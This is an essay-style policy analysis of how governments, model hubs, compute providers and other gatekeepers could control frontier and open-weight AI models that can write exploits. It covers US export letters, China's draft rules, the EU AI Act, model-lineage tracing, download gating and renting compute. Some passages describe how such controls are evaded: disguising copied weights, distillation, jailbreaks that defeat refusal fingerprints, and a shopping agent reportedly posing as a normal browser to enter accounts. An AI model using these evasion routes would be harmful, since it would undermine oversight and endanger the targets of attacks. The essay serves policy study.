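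On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave it only to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each partner by name. OpenAI received no export order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it says it limited the preview at the government's request, as the quickest way to a wider release. It adds that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had judged the model to be below its own Critical threshold for cyber risk.

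Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 19 days. Sol reached the general public on 9 July, 13 days after its preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration had approved the broad release and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named Lutnick among the officials involved.

A single two-week delay does little harm. But if a developer released a new model every two months and waited two weeks each time, most defenders would spend almost a quarter of the year with an older model than the partners on the government's list. OpenAI therefore has a stronger case against a permanent arrangement than it would have had against the June one.

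### Does clearance for export certify safety?

When Lutnick announced the lifting of the export control, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Hadas Gold of CNN reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Officials had been deciding a narrower question than whether the model was safe, but a hospital choosing software could easily take his statement to mean that the government had found it safe.

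The letter of 26 June concerned "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that safeguards were adequate "to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Four days later, Commerce removed the licence requirement altogether. Neither decision required officials to find that Fable gives accurate medical advice, refuses to help with pathogens, or stays within its instructions when running as an agent. Lutnick also said the work was meant to ensure "alignment across the US Government", meaning agreement between agencies.

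Some technical work supported the approval. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also reports that CAISI, part of Lutnick's own department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is useful evidence, but it comes from the company under review. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, it is hard to see which deficiency the government had to correct before lifting the order.

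The FDA forbids companies from presenting a registration as official approval. Here the Commerce Secretary himself called the result an approval, so a company that repeated his words would hardly be to blame for misleading anyone. Commerce could have prevented the confusion by publishing a short list of what it had and had not tested.

### From June to December

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. When a member asked about reported complaints from Amazon's chief executive, he said the directive rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Another member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route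 in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

A developer that hears this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, therefore calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The label fits in one important respect, because a developer that skips the review risks losing its customers overnight, even though no law requires it to get permission to release a model.

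The rules of the review remained secret. In August, Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that many details were confidential. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

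A government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn what worries the government. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the procedure or the means of appeal, and keeping those secret favours companies the government already trusts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies had read the rules while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

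In the administration's latest step, officials met on 3 December with companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures might catch a model that enters other people's systems in unexpected ways, but they don't determine who may use a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised oversight of AI companies, so Congress may press harder for the unpublished rules.

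### Whether officials make better gatekeepers

The main argument for public control is that a company has to weigh the harm its model could do to others against its own sales. An attack on a power grid, for example, harms many people who never bought anything from the company whose model made it possible. Even Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks.

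Governments also have the advantage of access to intelligence. A spy agency may learn that a foreign service is using a particular model, or of a weakness in a dam that no company knows about. But the stated reason for the June order was a report by a company's researchers, which Anthropic was also able to examine. Officials may have known more than they revealed. An independent body with security clearance could have checked any undisclosed intelligence, but the June process included no such check.

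The government could also favour some companies. When the order came, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the restrictions. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI could prepare for a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using. Published criteria would have protected Anthropic from bias and removed much of the suspicion about the government's motives.

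Trading access for cooperation also creates problems. When Anthropic announced that Fable was coming back, it listed commitments to the government that included early access to future models, staff for joint work and computing power for official tests. These commitments may well improve the tests, but they also make the examiners depend on the company they examine, and a smaller developer couldn't offer as much.

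A defender will find it harder to get around a government's refusal than a company's, because a government list can cover both Anthropic and OpenAI. A government should therefore give reasons and allow appeals, which private companies don't have to do. The June letters included neither reasons nor a way to appeal for the customers who lost access.

### China, the EU and published weights

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 items to the country's list of controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 export bans and 26 licence requirements. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The commerce ministry cited the risk that hostile groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government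 systems. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* also mentions AI that can write and alter malicious software on its own.

China's export bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and agents designed for settings such as national defence, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could need a licence. The Straits Times describes the second test as ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. It also lists training on "important data" as part of the licence rule, so the two accounts don't quite agree.

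China's draft rule would count deploying a covered model overseas as an export, much as Lutnick's letter treated foreign access. But China published the draft and took comments until 15 November, while Anthropic learned of the American rule from a private letter that applied at once. China also required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately, including those already under way. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry wants better information before it decides what to license.

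Providers can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on them. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make any promises from those talks binding. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

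| Measure | What officials look at | Can a release come first? | Who can read the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Yes, because the review is voluntary | Officials and some large companies |
| US export letter | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Yes, until a letter arrives | Officials |
| China's draft | Size, world ranking, training data, intended setting | Not abroad, if the model needs a licence | Everyone |
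| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | Yes | Everyone |

The European procedure is the fairest to providers, who can answer the evidence and challenge the decision in court. It is also likely to be slow, and a model might be on sale for months before the Commission finishes an evaluation. The Commission can sometimes get access to a model without using formal powers. On 1 June, the day before Trump signed his order, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. But the Commission's staff are foreign persons under US law, so a letter from the US government could end that access immediately.

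None of these governments has much control over weights that are already public. The US order did nothing about Kimi K2.7, which could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. US export rules generally exempt software that its owner has published. A recall order from the Commission would not remove downloaded copies.

China could do more, because it can act before its own developers publish. But its draft rule would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and other open-source exports would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. GLM-5.3 is far below the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, so the rule could have covered it only because of a high world ranking or its training data. The draft may matter more for how developers act before it takes effect, if it is why Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models.

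## Does the registry model work for weights that anyone can copy?

Because governments struggle to control published weights, several writers have asked whether AI could use an arrangement like that of the Internet registries, which have kept order for decades without fines or police. An article in Communications of the ACM takes the most favourable view. It credits ICANN and the regional registries, which hand out blocks of Internet addresses, with managing names and numbers openly and fairly, and presents their neutrality as a lesson for AI.

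Others doubt that AI has anything for such a body to manage. Chris McElroy observes in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that ICANN manages a root that has to be unique, while AI has no root. The root is the list where the search for any domain name begins. Mark Datysgeld adds in a comment on the article that a name works everywhere only if everyone uses the same root, which gives power to whoever controls it. People who use language models have no such common need and can copy, retrain and run the weights without asking anyone. Charles Mok, in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, likewise argues that Internet governance developed around unique resources. People wanted a single Internet, he writes, but most governments want several competing AIs.

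The comparison works better for agents than for copyable weights, because an agent and a tool need a common protocol, while a model on a private computer can write an exploit without one. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares Internet protocols with agent protocols such as MCP and concludes that both spread through network effects, because each new user makes a protocol more useful to the others. Official backing matters much less. In the 1980s the European Community and large computer companies supported OSI, a rival to the Internet's protocols. OSI failed, and by the early 1990s many of the committees designing it were coordinating their work by email over the Internet.

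We can infer from this when a registry has power over what it lists, though these writers do not go that far.

### Where a registry's power comes from

A registry has leverage when two parties must agree on an identifier and at least one of them checks it. For example, customers' computers find a shop's website by looking up its address in shared records. If the registry deletes the address, the lookup fails and the customers can't find the shop, even though its server is still running. The registry has this power because millions of computers consult the same records.

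A registry loses its leverage if nobody checks for registration. A browser and a server have to use the same code point for an encryption method, but neither checks with IANA that the number is registered, so RSA could ship Extended Random under a number it had picked itself.

A person who runs downloaded weights doesn't need a second party. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They never used Z.ai's API, so Z.ai had no opportunity to refuse them. A criminal could do the same. If he then attacked a hospital, the hospital would be a second party of sorts, but its server would receive ordinary network traffic that didn't name the model, and he wouldn't be asking for the hospital's agreement.

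The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers can do little to monitor misuse of open weights after release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code therefore encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

### Recognising a copy

A registry is also useful only if people can tell whether the model they have is the one listed. The usual way to check a file is with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. If a registry listed the hash of a model that had passed certain tests, a hospital could confirm that it had downloaded exactly that model.

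Hashes let honest users detect a swapped file, but they are nearly useless against someone who wants to disguise a model. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its hash but may leave its ability to write exploits almost intact. A blocklist containing only the original GLM-5.3's hash would miss all 37 quantisations linked from its model card.

Researchers therefore try to trace a model's descent. The easiest evidence to collect is what the publisher says, though this depends on the publisher's honesty and is often missing. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face's field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, and they cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Models' descriptions fill some of the gap. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that simply chose the first model named in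 a description found the right parent in 54% of 2,055 cases.

The weights are harder to falsify, because fine-tuning usually moves them only slightly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use this to test whether two models share an ancestor. In most language models, each block of a layer calculates a correction and adds it to the signal passing through. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrix that takes the signal into the block by the one that takes it out, which gives a square matrix M. Training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of M even in unrelated models, so they subtract it:

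R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then measure how closely the direction of each R in one model matches that of its counterpart in the other, and average the results. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

On small language models of about 30 million parameters, this score separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated ones. The related pairs included models that had been fine-tuned, quantised or stripped of many of their weights. Reordering and rescaling the weights without changing the model's behaviour is an easy way to disguise a copy, but it did not affect the score. The method also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2.

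Finding no errors in so few cases is weak evidence. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if the pair scores higher than every known unrelated model available for comparison. With n independent comparison models, this rule guarantees a false-match rate of at most 1 in n + 1, so seven models would guarantee only that the rate is no higher than 1 in 8.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can check a model in about two minutes because it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of it, instead of about 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false accusations in 107 comparisons. With so few tests, the false-accusation rate could still be almost 3%, and the tool might miss about one parent in five. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so scanning them all with a false-accusation rate of 1% would produce 29,000 false accusations. Bin Adil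 and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

The methods sometimes differ on which models count as related. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods often failed to distinguish independently trained models from different-sized models in one developer's series. One of those methods did worse than chance at telling the two groups apart. The paper's own measure separated them much better.

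Even a correct match may not show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell parent from child. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to infer the direction from the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. They tested this on 25 family trees built from three base models, a much tidier set than the models on Hugging Face.

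Distillation defeats every method that compares weights, because the new model can learn the old one's abilities without inheriting any of its weights. Investigators could compare the models' outputs instead, but *TokenPrint* (2026), which proposes one such comparison, warns that outputs can't reliably establish exact provenance. Another method, in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), identifies a model by how it represents refusals internally. This signal survives fine-tuning and quantisation but is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, and many misusers begin with such an attack.

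The weight-based methods also require the suspect model's weight file. A hub has that file, and so do the police if they seize a computer, but the hospital has only its server logs. Tracing is therefore more useful for settling licence disputes and removing unauthorised copies from hubs than for finding whoever attacked the hospital.

### Naming, describing, distributing and operating

The defence that identification is not endorsement comes from registries that only name things. IANA's entry for the number 513 names ML-KEM-768, but nobody can encrypt anything with the entry alone. A specification goes further because it describes how to build the method. Distributing something means handing over a working copy, and operating it means running it for someone else.

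A page on a model hub often gives a model's name, a card that reports its test results, and the files themselves, so it distributes the model as well as describing it. A critic who objects to Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 is probably less worried about Hugging Face's opinion of the model than about the 750 gigabytes of files it delivers. Hugging Face could truthfully say that listing the model isn't a recommendation, but that wouldn't answer the objection.

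Hugging Face may still be right to host the model. The disclaimer doesn't affect that decision, which depends on the file's marginal risk and on how many defenders need it, as the company's own security team needed GLM-5.2 in July.

Hugging Face already lets a publisher gate a repository so that anyone can read its page but only approved users can download its files. To request access, a user must log in, share a username and email address with the publisher, and accept the publisher's terms. The publisher can also ask other questions, such as where the applicant works. It can approve everyone automatically or review each request, and it can later cancel a user's access.

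Gating downloads with automatic approval does little more than collect email addresses. Manual approval could resemble the vetting at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the publisher loses control of the weights once someone has downloaded them. For example, Meta gated Llama 2 on Hugging Face, and another group posted an ungated copy on the same site. Gating also requires the publisher to choose it, and Z.ai did not.

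A hub can block downloads of a model without the publisher's involvement. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive forum, but left the model's page up. It could do the same for a dangerous exploit-writing model and keep the name, hashes, test results and a list of known descendants on the page. Researchers could still consult this record, much as programmers can still look up ciphers that the IETF discourages. Determined users would find the weights elsewhere. In 2023 the French company Mistral published a model as a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other without a hub. Disabling downloads would therefore mostly affect casual users, both honest and malicious.

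### Gates held by someone else

Even a person with private weights usually has to deal with others to accomplish anything, and some of those people can refuse.

| Situation | Who must cooperate | What they can check | Can they reverse their decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running downloaded weights | Nobody, if the user owns the hardware | Nothing | No, the copy stays with the user |
| Using a hosted model | The provider | Account, requests, history, proof of identity | Yes, except for output already delivered |
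| Downloading from a model hub | The hub, and the publisher if it gates the files | Account, email address, stated purpose, the file itself | Only for future downloads |
| An agent visiting a website | The website | Signature, login, network address, behaviour | Yes, at the next request |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | The manufacturer | Sequence, customer, institution | Yes, until the order ships |

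#### Browsers

Web browsers show how much power a relying party can have. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to the site's domain. Anyone can set up as an authority and sign certificates, but the certificates are of little use unless the visitor's browser trusts that authority. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities to trust through lists known as root programmes. To get on a list, an authority has to pass audits and follow detailed rules.

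The browser makers enforce these rules. In 2011 intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. The browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a much larger authority, after years of compliance failures, but would keep accepting older ones until they expired. The longest permitted life of a certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029, so a certificate issued by mistake will do harm for less time.

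The root programmes are private, but the law has begun to limit their discretion. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments supervise. Browsers may still take precautions if they have substantiated security concerns.

A hospital could apply the idea behind website certificates to AI by letting its computers load only models signed by developers it trusts. This would protect it from a model that somebody had tampered with, but not from an attacker, who would run his own model on a machine without that check. A valid website certificate also proves only who controls a domain, and plenty of fraudulent websites have one.

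#### Websites and agents

A website can check an agent at every visit. The oldest method is robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid, though compliance is voluntary. Many programs also send their name, but anyone can copy it. The IETF is therefore working on Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests with its operator's key. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, already accepts such signatures.

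An attacker's agent can skip the signature and look much like a person by controlling an ordinary browser, so a site that blocked every unsigned visitor would also block its human customers. Checking for signatures is more practical for actions that already require an account, such as paying or changing a password. The law is still unsettled. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts while posing as a normal Chrome browser.

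Tool servers may have a better chance to insist on identification, since agents can't blend in with human users there, but they would have to act soon. By February 2026, 15 months after MCP's launch, there were already more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. They warn that adding security later is difficult because a secure protocol then has to compete with an insecure one that everyone already uses.

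#### DNA manufacturers

Synthetic DNA has an advantage over both of these cases because the customer needs a physical product. Someone might use a private model to design a dangerous virus, but most people would still have to order the DNA. A careful manufacturer screens the sequence and the customer before shipping.

Not all manufacturers are careful, though. In an experiment described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to work. Manufacturers can apply an improvement like this to their next order.

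Legal requirements to screen DNA orders are weaker than the screening technology. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That December, the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law. Until such laws are widespread, a malicious customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Laboratories can also bypass suppliers by buying benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, and that DNA goes unscreened unless the machine checks it.

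Exploits have no equivalent of the DNA manufacturer, because an exploit is text, which the model produces in finished form. The closest thing to a relying party is the target's owner, who can require strong logins and install patches but can't ask attackers for their credentials.

### The encryption precedent

The 1990s export controls on encryption software offer a competing analogy, and a less encouraging one for anyone who hopes to restrict weights. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters used a gap in the rules, which covered software on a disk but not in a book. They printed PGP's source code,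 and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

The controls also faced a constitutional challenge in the United States. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled by two votes to one in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before those judges ruled.

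The panel's reasoning probably would not protect model weights. People read and discuss source code, but nobody can learn what a developer meant to say by reading hundreds of billions of numerical weights. Weights are more like a program's object code, and the panel confined its decision to source code. A developer could still argue that publishing weights is a form of scientific communication, and a court might agree.

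*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, finds that the encryption controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. But the motivated users who worried the security agencies most could still get it, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

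The controls also made law-abiding people less safe. To sell abroad, companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and web standards included it as an option. Some browsers and servers still supported it long after the rules had ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using it and read connections that should have been secure. A government that asked developers for a weakened export model might create a similar lasting problem, for instance if foreign hospitals came to depend on a model that was bad at finding software flaws.

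However, the analogy with PGP is misleading. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Frontier models therefore have far fewer potential publishers, and a government can find them. Encryption also differs from AI in the harm it can do. It mainly protects the person who uses it, and Vermeer judges its risks to national security to be smaller than those people now consider for AI. A control that delays an exploit-writing model by a few months could therefore be worthwhile, even though a similar delay to PGP was not.

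The biggest difference is hardware. Anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on an ordinary home computer, but a copy of GLM-5.3 is no use to someone without the hardware to run it. Vermeer lists controllable physical assets among the things encryption lacked, and he finds that governments have generally had more success controlling physical things than information. AI, unlike encryption, depends on large numbers of expensive chips.

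### Computing providers as gatekeepers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that chips are a good point of control because officials can detect, count and withhold them, and because very few companies make the best ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposes that companies that rent out chips should keep records, verify customers and help enforce the rules.

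The case for a registry is strongest for training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which a cloud provider can hardly overlook. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

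Running a finished model is much less conspicuous. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used to test GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six would have just enough to hold GLM-5.3, and a standard server with eight would run it comfortably. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but at an assumed but plausible rental price of $3 per chip per hour, it would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day, which a small criminal group could easily afford.

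This shows how cheap misuse has become, but it is also a reason to check customers. Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models will rent chips from a company that takes their payment and can close their account. Without that company, no second party is involved when someone runs downloaded weights. A provider could ask for proof of identity from anyone who rents eight or more of the best chips, and would then have a name to give the police after an attack.

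The provider would have a harder time stopping the attack in the first place. A server running GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital looks much the same from outside as one running it to review the hospital's own code. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect its customers' files and requests, and many companies rent servers because the provider promises not to do that. Some of the newest chips encrypt the customer's data even while they process it. Searching for known models by hash would fail because even a small change to the weights changes the hash, and the tracing methods would need access to the weights in memory.

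Attackers could also avoid the check by renting in a country that doesn't require it, breaking into a legitimate customer's account, or using a smaller model. Datysgeld argues that open models running on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already do a very wide range of legal and illegal tasks. He presents no tests, and a model that small is unlikely to match GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. But small models have been improving. The GLM-5.3-Flash exploit took only about $20 of computing, and no provider could usefully investigate every customer who spends that much.

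Checks on rented computing would therefore help most soon after the release of a very large model, when few people can run it at home and defenders are still fixing the flaws it can find. They would help less each month as developers published smaller models with the same abilities.
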